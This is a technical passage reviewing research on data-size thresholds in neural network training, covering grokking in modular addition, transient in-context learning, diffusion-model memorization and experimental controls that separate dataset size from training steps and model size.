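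Part of the gap probably comes from comparing an unlucky network with more typical ones. The network with 2,000 pairs came from the search for unusual seeds, while another of Varma's networks solved every pair with 1,532. On small training sets, networks that started from the generalizing solution also reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so the networks trained from scratch had missed a better solution. The lower figure from retraining is therefore closer to the point where the best circuits of each kind are equally efficient, but an experimenter predicting whether a new network will generalize needs the figure from training from scratch.

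Other groups' measurements on modular addition widen the range further. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found that networks trained on 1,500 pairs stayed below 50 per cent test accuracy, while 2,000 pairs were enough for full accuracy. Networks at the threshold took about 3,500 steps to generalize. The main settings they list match Varma's (one layer, width 128, four attention heads, the whole training set in every step, and the same learning rate and weight decay), yet Varma's networks often needed millions of epochs at similar training set sizes. Some other difference must have a very large effect on speed.

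Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained networks on addition modulo 107. The networks did not generalize from 25 per cent of the pairs or less, and the researchers describe 25 per cent as the threshold below which generalization becomes impossible. But their runs lasted at most 30,000 epochs, whereas Varma's network, trained on 12 per cent of its table, generalized after about 18 million epochs.

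| Experiment | Procedure | Where the outcome changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | From scratch, 40,000 epochs | Between 20 and 30% of pairs |
| Singh and colleagues | From scratch, 15,000 to 30,000 epochs | Between 25 and 30% |
| Zhu and colleagues | From scratch, a few thousand steps to generalize | Between 12 and 16% |
| Varma and colleagues | From scratch, millions of epochs | Around 12 to 16%, depending on the seed |
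| Varma and colleagues | Retraining a network that has generalized | About 70% test accuracy at 6 to 8% |

Singh and colleagues also got a network to generalize from less data. They trained it on 20 per cent of the pairs while also training it to match the output probabilities of another network that had already solved addition modulo 113, a method called *distillation*. The network generalized quickly. The thresholds in the table therefore apply to training on correct answers alone, and giving the network more information with each example can lower them.

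### How many pairs modular addition needs

A threshold can also arise because the training examples don't determine the rule. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, using ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which has 55 distinct pairs if order doesn't matter. Their network gives each number a learned position in space, adds the two positions and passes the result to a decoder that produces the answer. Suppose the training set contains both 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, which equal 14. If the decoder gives different outputs for different inputs, the network can fit both examples only if the positions of 6 and 8 have the same sum as the positions of 5 and 9.

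Each such coincidence in the training set gives one equation. With enough equations, the only possible arrangement is a line of evenly spaced numbers, and a network with that arrangement can also answer sums that were not in the training set. Liu and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen training set should start to force this arrangement when it contains about 40 per cent of the pairs, and trained networks changed at about the same point.

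The calculation also explains why learning slows down near the threshold. In the simplified model, the slowest part of the arrangement settles in a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ measures how strongly the equations constrain that part. Below the threshold, λ is usually zero, so the line never forms. Just above the threshold, λ is small and the line forms slowly. Adding more data increases λ, so the line forms faster.

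The model fits its small problem well, but its network is built to add positions, so it has much less freedom than a transformer. Varma and colleagues also say that the model cannot explain semi-grokking. It does show that a sharp transition can happen as the training set size varies without competition between two solutions that both fit the data.

The full table for addition modulo p has p² pairs. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses how many of them a simple two-layer network needs at different stages of training. Early in training, the weights barely move from their random starting values, and the network behaves like a predictor with fixed features. This is called the kernel regime. The features treat all the symbols alike, so learning the real table is as hard as learning one with shuffled symbols. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such a predictor has a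 large squared error on the full table unless it sees a constant fraction of the p² pairs, although a wide enough network can fit its training set in this regime. They leave open whether the share of wrong answers must also be large.

Later in training, the weights move further and the network develops new features. The group considers networks whose *margin*, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one, is large relative to their largest weight. They prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about p^(5/3) pairs are enough for these networks to generalize, and their experiments fit this rate.

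The required fraction of the table therefore shrinks as p grows. If the modulus becomes eight times larger, the table has 64 times as many pairs but the network needs only 32 times as many, so the required fraction halves. A critical percentage measured at modulus 113 should not be applied to another modulus. The formula also doesn't give the number of pairs needed at a given p, because it leaves out the constant factor.

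The amount of training data needed also depends on the type of network. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) proved that networks of constant width whose units compute sines need only about p pairs, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Sines suit modular addition because its solution lies on a circle. The amount also depends on the operation. Power's networks generally needed less data when the order of the two inputs made no difference, and they failed to learn x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 even when trained on 95 per cent of its table.

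When the training set is much larger than the threshold, the delay between fitting it and generalizing disappears. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) explains this by treating each training example as a constraint on the weights, so adding examples can only shrink the region of weights that fit them all. In experiments on powers modulo 1997, the region that fitted the training data became more closely aligned with the region that fitted the validation data as the dataset grew. Grokking then disappeared, and a network either learned the task or failed to train.

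However, more data does not always make generalization faster. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) distinguishes the training set size at which a network first generalizes from the size at which it generalizes fastest. It cites 2025 experiments on parity (deciding whether the number of ones in the input is odd) in which networks generalized from smaller datasets but failed to learn a larger one within the same training budget. A sweep that starts with a very large training set could therefore miss a range of sizes that work.

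### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency theory depends on weight decay, yet Power's network for division modulo 97 generalized without any. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, but not wrong. They suggest that gradient descent has some other tendency that also favours efficient circuits, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of this tendency and weight decay. That would explain why grokking takes longer with less weight decay but still happens without it.

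The extra tendency could plausibly come from gradient descent itself. On networks like Mohamadi's, gradient descent with cross-entropy keeps increasing the margin relative to the weight norm even with no penalty on the weights, and a large margin for a given norm is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. But Power's network used Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and research that Mohamadi and colleagues cite links Adam to the size of the largest single weight, whereas weight decay acts on the sum of squared weights. If these two measures rank the circuits differently, the critical size without weight decay could differ from the one in Varma's experiments, and it might shift as weight decay became very weak. The ungrokking curves do not test this, because those networks all had weight decay.

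Singh and colleagues also argue that their results refute explanations based on weight decay. With distillation, their networks generalized without weight decay, even as their weight norm rose. But distillation gives a network information from one that has already found a generalizing solution, so this result provides little evidence about why a network would find that solution when trained only on correct answers. When they trained networks on 30 per cent of the pairs without distillation or weight decay, the networks had not generalized after 15,000 epochs.

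### Size against the ratio of fact types

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers could learn to combine facts. They trained the networks on invented "atomic facts", such as "A's wife is B" and "B was born in 1964", and on inferred facts that follow from two atomic facts, such as "A's wife was born in 1964". They then tested the networks on inferred facts absent from training. With 2,000 invented people or things, the networks fitted the training set after about 14,000 steps, when test accuracy was at most 9.2 per cent. Test accuracy approached 100 per cent only after about 50 times as many steps.

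When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, the networks generalized sooner. With 18 inferred facts for every atomic one, test accuracy reached 96.7 per cent before the network had finished fitting the training set. They then held the ratio at 9 and enlarged the dataset by adding people and things. The gap between fitting and generalizing, measured in epochs, stayed about the same. They concluded that the distribution of the data, not its size, is critical.

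Wang and colleagues show that the efficiency theory accounts for this result. Let A be the number of atomic facts and φ the ratio. A memorizing network must store (1 + φ)A facts. A generalizing network stores at most 2A, one copy of each atomic fact for the first step of the inference and one for the second. Memorizing therefore takes at least (1 + φ)/2 times as much storage, which is 5 times at φ = 9 and 9.5 times at φ = 18. This multiple does not depend on A.

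The experiment does not show that size is unimportant for a fixed task, because the problem grew along with the dataset. Every new person or thing added 20 atomic facts that any solution had to store. If A stays fixed, φ can only be raised by adding inferred facts, which also raises N. The threshold is then a number of examples proportional to the size of the problem. The number of examples relative to the number of facts a generalizing network has to store is more informative than the raw number, and comparisons of datasets should report both.

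Wang's measurements also concern how quickly networks generalize, so they do not show at what ratio a network would keep memorizing forever. Training for the same number of epochs does not equalize computation either, since at a fixed batch size an epoch on a dataset twice as large takes twice as many steps.

### From arithmetic to text

Zhu and colleagues looked for a critical dataset size in classifying IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews as positive or negative. One-layer transformers showed no clear delay in generalization on this text under ordinary training, so the group multiplied the starting weights by 10. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had used larger starting weights to produce grokking on images, language and molecules. With the enlarged weights, a network trained on IMDB fitted its training reviews while its test accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, the level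 of guessing. Test accuracy then jumped to about 87 per cent after roughly 350,000 steps.

Test accuracy changed more gradually with training set size on text than on modular addition. On IMDB, networks reached about 67 per cent with too little data and about 80 per cent with more. On Yelp, cutting the training set from about 350,000 reviews to a tenth of that lowered accuracy by only about 5 points. Zhu and colleagues also describe the transitions on text as smoother, and suggest that this is because the datasets are larger and the structure of language is messier.

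Zhu and colleagues define the critical dataset size as the smallest number of examples with which a network reaches a chosen test accuracy. Any learning curve that rises to that accuracy has such a point, so their results do not establish a critical size in Varma's sense, where memorizing and generalizing are equally efficient. They did not measure whether the two were equally efficient at that point. Their experiments also disagree with others about how the critical size changes with the network. They report that larger models need more data on IMDB, while *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) finds that wider models need less on modular addition.

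Varma and colleagues give a reason to expect smoother changes on natural data. A sharp switch in modular addition depends on having two groups of circuits, one that memorizes and one that solves every case, with none of intermediate efficiency. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they develop. If each has its own critical dataset size, overall performance could improve gradually as the dataset grows, even if single abilities appear abruptly. An experimenter looking for a threshold in a model trained on text would then do better to measure one narrow ability than average accuracy.

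## Separating the amount of data from training time and compute

An experimenter who enlarges a training set has to change something else as well, because a run of S steps and E epochs on N examples with batch size B obeys

S × B = E × N

Suppose the batch size is 100 and the training set grows from 10,000 examples to 100,000. One epoch then takes 1,000 steps instead of 100. If every run lasts 10,000 steps, the network trains for 100 epochs on the small set and 10 on the large one. If every run lasts 10 epochs, it trains for 1,000 steps on the small set and 10,000 on the large one. A change in what the network learns could come from the extra examples or from the tenfold difference in epochs or steps.

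### Fixed steps and fixed epochs

With fixed steps, every network gets the same number of weight updates and uses the same compute. If only the network with 100,000 examples generalizes, extra training can't be the reason. But that network also had fewer chances to memorize, because it saw each example 10 times, compared with 100 times for the network with 10,000 examples. The network with less data might have generalized early and then switched to memorizing. A fixed-steps sweep measures what a given amount of compute achieves at each dataset size, but it can't establish that the smaller dataset was too small to generalize from.

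When the number of epochs is fixed, every network sees each of its training examples equally often, but a network with more data gets more updates. Suppose a network needs 5,000 steps to generalize, whatever the size of its training set. If it trains for 10 epochs with a batch size of 100, it will fail with 10,000 examples and succeed with 100,000. The apparent data threshold is entirely due to the number of steps. The same problem arises in fine-tuning, where adding examples of a special kind can also add steps.

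Raising the batch size in proportion to N keeps both steps and epochs equal across dataset sizes. In the example, a batch size of 1,000 for the larger dataset gives both datasets 100 steps per epoch. Each step on the larger dataset then takes ten times as much compute, and the larger batches make updates less noisy, so the best learning rate may change. Nanda's runs used this approach, with the whole training set in every step.

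No single sweep can separate all these effects, but an experimenter can save checkpoints during each run and plot the outcome against both dataset size and training steps. A threshold then appears as a boundary, and a sweep that stops every run at the same step crosses it at only one point. In grokking, longer training moves the boundary towards smaller datasets, because networks that had only memorized eventually generalize. In other experiments, networks that had generalized later memorize, so longer training moves the boundary towards larger datasets.

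### Networks that generalize and then memorize

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* how much it can matter when training stops. They trained transformers on prompts containing eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and a ninth image for the network to label. The training set had 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each. Three of the eight labelled images showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from the prompt. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead.

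To find out which method a network used, the group tested it on prompts in which two characters had the labels 0 and 1, assigned at random each time. Memorized labels do not help on these prompts, and guessing gets half the answers right. An earlier experiment by Chan, Santoro and colleagues used the same settings but stopped at 500,000 steps, when accuracy on this test was still rising. In runs of up to 50 million steps, accuracy on the test peaked and then declined, while the network slowly got better at labelling characters from memory. Training loss kept falling throughout, so it gave no sign that in-context learning was disappearing.

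With more characters, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly. The group also compared two training sets of 256,000 image-label pairs each. One had 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each, and the other had 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each. In-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 characters. Varying the number of characters and stopping every run at the same step could therefore reveal a threshold for in-context learning, which would probably be higher after longer training. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the decline, at least within the length of the runs. The group used only two seeds per setting, but the decline also appeared at different network depths and with inputs taken from a language model's word representations.

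The later solution may be only partly memorization. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), the network ended with a hybrid that relied on both its weights and the prompt. This hybrid shared internal components with in-context learning, so the two solutions competed but also helped each other develop. In-context learning persisted in one set-up, so it does not always disappear.

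Transience also affects the regression experiment. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sets of 1 to 32,768 regression vectors (tasks). At the end of training, networks trained on up to 128 tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. Networks trained on 182 and 256 tasks fell between the two.

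However, with between 16 and 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell during training towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorizing predictor. Carroll and colleagues traced the networks' outputs and found that with very few tasks, the outputs moved straight towards the memorizing predictor. As the number of tasks rose, the path bent further towards ridge regression before turning to the memorizing predictor. Above the threshold, the outputs went to ridge regression and stayed there.

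The position of the threshold therefore depends on which checkpoint the experimenter reports. Using the last checkpoint puts it between 128 and 362 tasks. Using the checkpoint with the lowest error on new tasks would lower the apparent threshold, because many of the networks trained on fewer tasks would look more like ridge regression. Both choices are valid, but the last checkpoint shows where training ends up, while the lowest-error checkpoint shows what the network could do at some point during training.

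### A map over steps and tasks

Wurgaft and colleagues measured the whole boundary in three settings. In the simplest, each task is an urn containing balls of several types in fixed proportions. The network sees a sequence of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next. The memorizing predictor works out which of the M training urns fits the draws so far, while the generalizing predictor estimates the proportions from the counts. The second setting is linear regression. In the third, each task is an item with a label, and the network labels a noisy copy of an item that also appears in the prompt. The memorizing predictor uses its list of training items, and the generalizing predictor finds the matching item in the prompt.

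For each setting, the group trained networks at many values of M, saved checkpoints and scored each one by its relative distance, from 0 for the generalizing predictor to 1 for the memorizing one. Plotted against steps and M, the scores formed one memorizing region and one generalizing region in all three settings. At a fixed number of steps, networks went from memorizing to generalizing as M increased, which is the task-diversity threshold. At a fixed, intermediate M, they went from generalizing back to memorizing with more steps, which is transience. Varying M and training a single network for longer can therefore reveal the same boundary.

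Wurgaft and colleagues explain the position of the boundary as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, but it is more complex, because it has to include a list of every task. They combine the two in a formula for η, the logarithm of the odds that a network behaves like the memorizing predictor:

η = γ S^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's training loss is, and ΔK is how much higher its complexity is. The constant α allows for diminishing returns, since the network learns less from each extra step than from the one before, and γ sets the overall strength of the loss term. A third constant, β, adjusts how heavily complexity counts within ΔK. To estimate complexity, the group measured the compressed size of the code and data that each predictor needs.

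Early in training S is small, so the complexity term dominates, η is negative and the network generalizes. The loss term grows with S and eventually exceeds the complexity term, so the network begins to memorize. Adding tasks lengthens the memorizing predictor's list, which raises ΔK. It also makes the two predictors' answers more alike, which lowers ΔL. Both changes delay the switch. The switch comes when η = 0, which happens at step

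S* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

As a made-up example, let α be 0.5, so the exponent is 2. If doubling the number of tasks doubles ΔK and leaves ΔL unchanged, the switch comes four times as late. If ΔL also halves, it comes 16 times as late. In both cases, time to transience grows more than proportionally with M, so the threshold grows less than proportionally with the stopping time. Training for 100 times as many steps raises the threshold tenfold in the first case and only about threefold in the second.

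The group fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of some checkpoints from 11 training runs and used the formula to predict the outputs of other checkpoints. They repeated this for 72 maps with different network widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions. Predictions for regression explained 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' outputs on average, and the fit was also close in the other two settings. In the urn experiment, time to transience grew faster than in proportion to M, as predicted, but the last two measured points fell off the predicted curve because those networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than the formula allows.

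This is strong evidence that a trade-off of this form describes the boundary, but the three constants came from networks trained in the same setting. Once an experimenter has measured part of the map, the formula can predict the rest, but it can't predict the threshold before any network has been trained. It also leaves out the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the network well, and it has only been tested where two predictors account for nearly all of the behaviour.

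Raventós and colleagues found slower growth, with time to the turning point increasing only as M to the power 0.47, but they timed a different event. They recorded when a network was closest to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues recorded when it was halfway to the memorizing predictor. A network could turn early and then take a long time to get halfway, so the two results may not conflict.

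Carroll and colleagues give a similar explanation, based on a theory of Bayesian statistics, in which the loss advantage of memorizing grows in proportion to the number of samples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that number. They measured the complexity of trained networks by estimating how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly. As expected, the complexity of memorizing networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at around the number of tasks where transience began. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, and they suggest that these networks may not have memorized completely.

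Their theory also implies that a network should always stop using ridge regression eventually, but their networks kept using it when trained on 362 or more tasks. They list four possible reasons: limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between Bayesian inference and network training. Their experiments didn't determine which was responsible.

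### Diffusion models and the time to memorize

The relation between dataset size and training time is simpler in diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training examples such as images, and generates new examples by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. A model that minimized its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so memorizing again gives the lowest loss.

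Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The models produced good images after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training photograph, which is about 307,000 steps with 1,024 photographs and about 2.5 million with 8,192.

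If training stops at a fixed number of steps, this produces a threshold in dataset size that comes only from the stopping time. After 1 million steps, only models trained on fewer than about 3,300 photographs would have started copying them. After 3 million steps, the threshold would be about 10,000. Bonnaire and colleagues confirmed that the threshold moved when they stopped training at three and eight times the training time at which the images became good. They expect it to eventually stop moving at a dataset size too large for the model to memorize.

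Training every model for the same number of epochs would hide the threshold. The group used batches of 512 for all but the smallest datasets, so for those datasets 300 × N steps is 300 × 512 = 153,600 epochs, whatever the value of N. If every run were shorter than that, no model would copy its training data, and if every run were longer, every model large enough to memorize its data would copy it.

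The number of times a model sees an image does not determine when the model starts to copy that image, although this arithmetic seems to suggest that it does. When a model trains on the whole dataset at every step, it sees every image once per step. If the number of repeats determined when copying began, models with large and small datasets would therefore start at the same step, but the starting point was still proportional to N. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) also found that copying began after almost the same number of steps with small batches as with the whole dataset. In the regression sweep, by contrast, the result depended on steps multiplied by batch size. An experimenter therefore has to check which measure of training time applies before deciding what to hold equal.

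Favero and colleagues explain the proportionality with a simplified model in which a network learns each component of its target at a separate rate. A component that reflects the whole population of images is learned at a rate that hardly depends on N. A component that marks the exact position of one training image involves only 1/N of the data, so its rate is proportional to 1/N and learning it takes time proportional to N. The calculation gives only a minimum time, but simulations of small networks matched its scaling.

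They found the same proportionality in an image model with about 500 million parameters and a text model with about 165 million. Switching to Adam, the optimizer that most diffusion models use, changed the starting point by a constant factor. In another experiment, they trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same noise. The images were nearly identical until copying began, and then each model's images became more like its own training set. The largest image dataset in either group's main experiments was Bonnaire's, with 32,768 photographs, so these results do not test the law at sizes close to those of commercial training sets.

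Some thresholds in the amount of training data remain no matter when training stops. Favero and colleagues also trained diffusion models on strings from an invented grammar, whose rules should in theory take about 4,096 strings to learn in full. With 256 strings, a model produced grammatical output only when it copied its training set, so stopping earlier would not have helped. With 16,384, it learned to produce new grammatical strings before it began copying. This threshold reflects too little information in the training data, and distinguishing it from one that depends on when training stops requires varying both the amount of data and the number of training steps.

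### Repeating fewer examples

In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) found cases where training on more distinct examples hurt performance when compute was fixed. They trained transformers with 35 million parameters to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every network processed 600 million examples in total, but the number of distinct examples varied.

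| Distinct examples (N) | Average repeats | Mean accuracy | Networks reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 120 | 3.8% | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | About 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The results change sharply twice as the amount of data increases. Networks trained on 10 million examples or fewer overfitted, doing well on those examples but not on new ones. Networks trained on 100 million or more hardly learned anything. If the sweep had started at 25 million, it would have looked as though extra data destroyed the ability to multiply.

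The upper change depends partly on training time. Charton and Kempe trained 19 networks on 100 million examples for longer. One had learned the task after processing 1 billion examples, and five had after 2 billion, when each example had appeared about 20 times. That success rate of 26 per cent was close to that of the networks with 25 million and 50 million examples. This suggests that a network needs to be trained on each example a certain number of times, although the evidence is thin because results vary so much between seeds. None of the 19 networks that received new examples throughout had learned the task after 2 billion.

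In their experiments on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the best dataset size grew with the length of training. After processing 30 million examples, networks trained on 1 million or 5 million distinct examples did best. The best size was 10 million at 150 million to 300 million processed examples, and 25 million from 450 million to about 1 billion. Networks trained on small datasets learned faster at first, but then overfitted and stopped improving.

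Repeating only part of the data avoids this trade-off. In one version, the group drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed, random set of 50,000 and generated the rest afresh. These networks correctly identified an average of 67 of the 100 divisors tested, compared with 25 without the repeated set. The method failed when each batch held only repeated or only new examples. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that repetition also speeds up learning on a recall task, in which a network retrieves the value paired with a key. That result measures accuracy on training data, so it doesn't show whether repetition causes overfitting.

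Charton and Kempe's main experiments used one learning rate, 0.00001, for every dataset size. They report that the benefit of repetition held across optimizers, but a learning rate that suits repeated data may be too low for data the network sees only once. Raventós and colleagues had allowed for this by trying up to three learning rates at each setting.

### Controls for a sweep over data

Equal steps and equal epochs each rule out one explanation for a threshold, so a sweep run both ways is more convincing than one run either way alone. Training to convergence is a stronger control, but the experimenter has to define convergence by the behaviour being studied, such as accuracy on new tasks, because transience doesn't show up in training loss and grokking doesn't show up in training accuracy. A learning rate that decays to zero can also make a model look converged when it isn't, which may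 have happened in the regression sweep.

Researchers can approach a threshold from both sides by starting some networks from random weights and others from a solution that already generalizes. If both starting points give the same threshold, it is less likely to depend on whether training happened to find a solution. In modular addition, they gave different thresholds.

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
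|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | More weight updates as the cause | Fewer repeats of each example |
| Equal epochs | Fewer repeats of each example as the cause | More updates and more compute |
| Training to convergence | A threshold that exists only because training stopped early | Very slow changes after the last checkpoint |
| Learning rate retuned at each point | A rate that suits only some dataset sizes | Effects of the schedule, if it always decays to zero |
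| Approaching the threshold from both sides | Failure to find a solution that training would keep | Effects of step count, if the runs are short |
| Reporting the checkpoint rule | A hidden switch between best and final checkpoints | Whether the reported checkpoint would last under longer training |

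## Separating the amount of data from model size

Network size can move a data threshold as much as training time can. Suppose an experimenter plots each trained network by its number of training examples N (horizontal axis) and its number of parameters, or weights (vertical axis), and marks the networks that generalized. The marked points usually fill one region of the plot. The experimenter may cross the edge of this region by moving horizontally, adding data at a fixed network size, or by moving vertically, enlarging the network on fixed data. The first crossing looks like a data-axis transition and the second like a scale-wise transition.

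If larger networks need less data to generalize, enlarging a network that fails to generalize can make it succeed. If they need more, enlarging a network that generalizes can make it memorize. Finding out which is true requires a grid of training runs that varies both the amount of data and model size. Larger networks need less data in some published grids and more in others.

### Larger networks that need fewer examples

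*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* contains such a grid for addition modulo 113. It covers one-layer transformers of seven widths from 32 to 64, trained on 2,000 to 4,000 pairs in steps of 200. With 11 seeds for each combination, there were 847 networks. All of them fitted their training pairs within a few epochs, so they differed only in whether they later generalized.

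Networks of width 64 reached near-perfect test accuracy with about 3,000 pairs, while those of width 32 needed about 4,000. Intermediate widths followed the same trend. At every width, accuracy rose over a range of about 1,000 pairs. The group attributes this rise to semi-grokking, but the curves are averages over seeds, so a growing share of fully successful networks would produce similar curves.

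The group also fixed the number of pairs and varied the width from 4 to 100. With 4,000 or 5,000 pairs, test accuracy rose steadily with width. With 2,600 pairs, it rose, fell to zero at widths of 24 to 40, then rose again. With 3,000 pairs, it dipped less, at widths of 28 to 36. An experimenter who started at width 24 with 2,600 pairs would see an ability appear in larger networks without knowing that some smaller networks also had part of it.

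*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* explains the dip with two limits. As width grows, the critical dataset size falls and memorization capacity, the number of examples the network can store, rises. The researchers measured capacity by giving all 12,769 pairs random answers and counting how many a network could fit. The narrowest networks can't store the whole training set, so they lower their training loss by learning part of the rule. Networks of middling width can store the whole set and memorize it instead. In wider networks, the generalizing circuit becomes more efficient than memorizing. The explanation predicts a deeper dip on a harder problem, and the researchers found one for (a + b)² modulo 113, where accuracy at width 24 fell to zero with 3,000 pairs.

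Other material in the training set can also change the model size at which an ability appears. The group mixed 3,000 addition pairs with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction pairs that had random answers, which a network can only memorize. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than the one that learned addition alone. The group argues that a network needs spare capacity before it can generalize on one task while memorizing another. However, doubling the random data hardly changed the required size, which is surprising if capacity was the constraint. The baseline was also fragile, since 3,000 pairs is right at the threshold for the smallest network tested.

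### Mapping the number of tasks against size

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) varied the number of tasks, M, instead of the number of examples. They made each task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels with a random linear projection and shuffling which label belonged to which digit. A transformer read a sequence of 100 images from one task and predicted each image's label using the labelled images before it. A single grid of results took up to 1,000 training runs.

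A simple feedforward network, trained for comparison, saw one image at a time. It had no examples to work from, so it had to store every task in its weights, and the number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size. Transformers that were large enough and trained on enough tasks departed from this linear relationship. They could fit a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, and only they solved new ones. This change required at least 2¹³ = 8,192 training tasks. Small transformers failed to solve new tasks even when trained on many, as did large transformers trained on few.

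Near the threshold, the outcome also depended on the random seed. Kirsch and colleagues trained 32 small transformers at each of several numbers of tasks. At around 6,000 tasks, the final training losses fell into two clusters, one for networks that memorized and one for networks that generalized. With more tasks, every network generalized.

The limit on training time created another boundary on the map. Every run in one experiment lasted 50,000 steps, and with too many tasks the loss was still on an early plateau when training stopped. More tasks lengthened the plateau and larger batches shortened it. In a sweep with small batches, extra tasks could therefore appear to prevent generalization, even though those networks might have generalized or memorized with more training.

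Kirsch and colleagues compared several types of network and found that parameter count predicted in-context learning poorly. The amount of information a network could carry forward from the examples it had already read was a better predictor. Transformers have a lot of this memory because they keep a separate record for each earlier example. An experimenter who compares architectures by parameter count alone could mistake an effect of memory for an effect of size.

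### Why size moves the threshold in opposite directions

In the regression and Markov-chain sweeps, larger networks kept memorizing up to a larger number of tasks, though this threshold levelled off as networks grew further. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion models of three widths, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals) and on photographs of churches. Wider models needed larger training sets before they switched from copying training images to producing new ones, which Pham attributes to their greater capacity to memorize. In modular addition, however, wider networks switched at smaller training sets.

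The difference depends on which solution gains more from the extra size. If cost is measured as in the efficiency theory, the threshold is G/c, where G is the cost of the generalizing solution and c is the cost of storing one example. In a made-up example, G is 4,000 and c is 1, so the threshold is 4,000 examples. If doubling the width cuts G by 40 per cent and c by 20 per cent, the threshold falls to 2,400/0.8 = 3,000. If doubling the width instead halves c and leaves G unchanged, the threshold rises to 8,000.

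In the regression and image experiments, a small network has too few parameters to memorize its training data, and adding parameters makes memorization possible. The extra parameters help the generalizing solution less, because a small network can already represent it. In the modular addition grid, every network of width 32 or more could already memorize its training pairs, so extra width mainly helped the generalizing solution.

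It isn't settled how width helps there. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* assumes that the critical size falls with width, which its grid supports, but does not derive this. Larger networks might have a more efficient generalizing circuit, or they might find one sooner, before training stops. Song and Ye (2026) give some support for the second possibility in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They trained two-layer transformers on half of the table for modular division, with widths from 10 to 1,000 and ten seeds per setting. The number of epochs needed to generalize fell slightly faster than in inverse proportion to the number of parameters.

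Song and Ye also measured how long networks of each size took to memorize random answers, and found that this time fell even more steeply with size. Small networks therefore generalized before they could memorize and showed no delay between fitting the training set and solving the test pairs, while larger ones memorized first and grokked. So a larger network can need fewer examples to generalize and still be more likely to memorize first. Recording only final accuracy would miss this, and recording only the delay could suggest that size harms generalization.

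The size at which the two times were equal almost perfectly predicted the order in which delays appeared across ten moduli, but it overestimated the size at which they appeared by about 48 per cent. Memorization capacity was a worse predictor, because some networks with more than enough capacity for the training set still generalized without a delay. Song and Ye also predicted from their fitted curves that above a modulus of about 168, no network of any size would consistently show a delay. They found no such cases at 193, 197 or 199, but found five between 173 and 191.

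### When the data outgrow the network

A network can also fit only a limited amount of training data. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) gave the early account of what happens near this limit. It defined a network's *effective model complexity* as the largest number of examples on which its training procedure reaches close to zero training error. This number depends on the length of training as well as the network's size, since longer training lets a network fit more examples.

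Test error often peaks when the number of examples is close to the most the network can fit. The usual explanation is that a network that can only just fit its data has almost no choice of solution, so any noise in the labels distorts the whole solution. With many fewer examples, the network can fit the noise and still find a good solution, and with many more it can't fit the noise. As model size grows, error falls, rises to the peak and falls again, which researchers call *double descent*.

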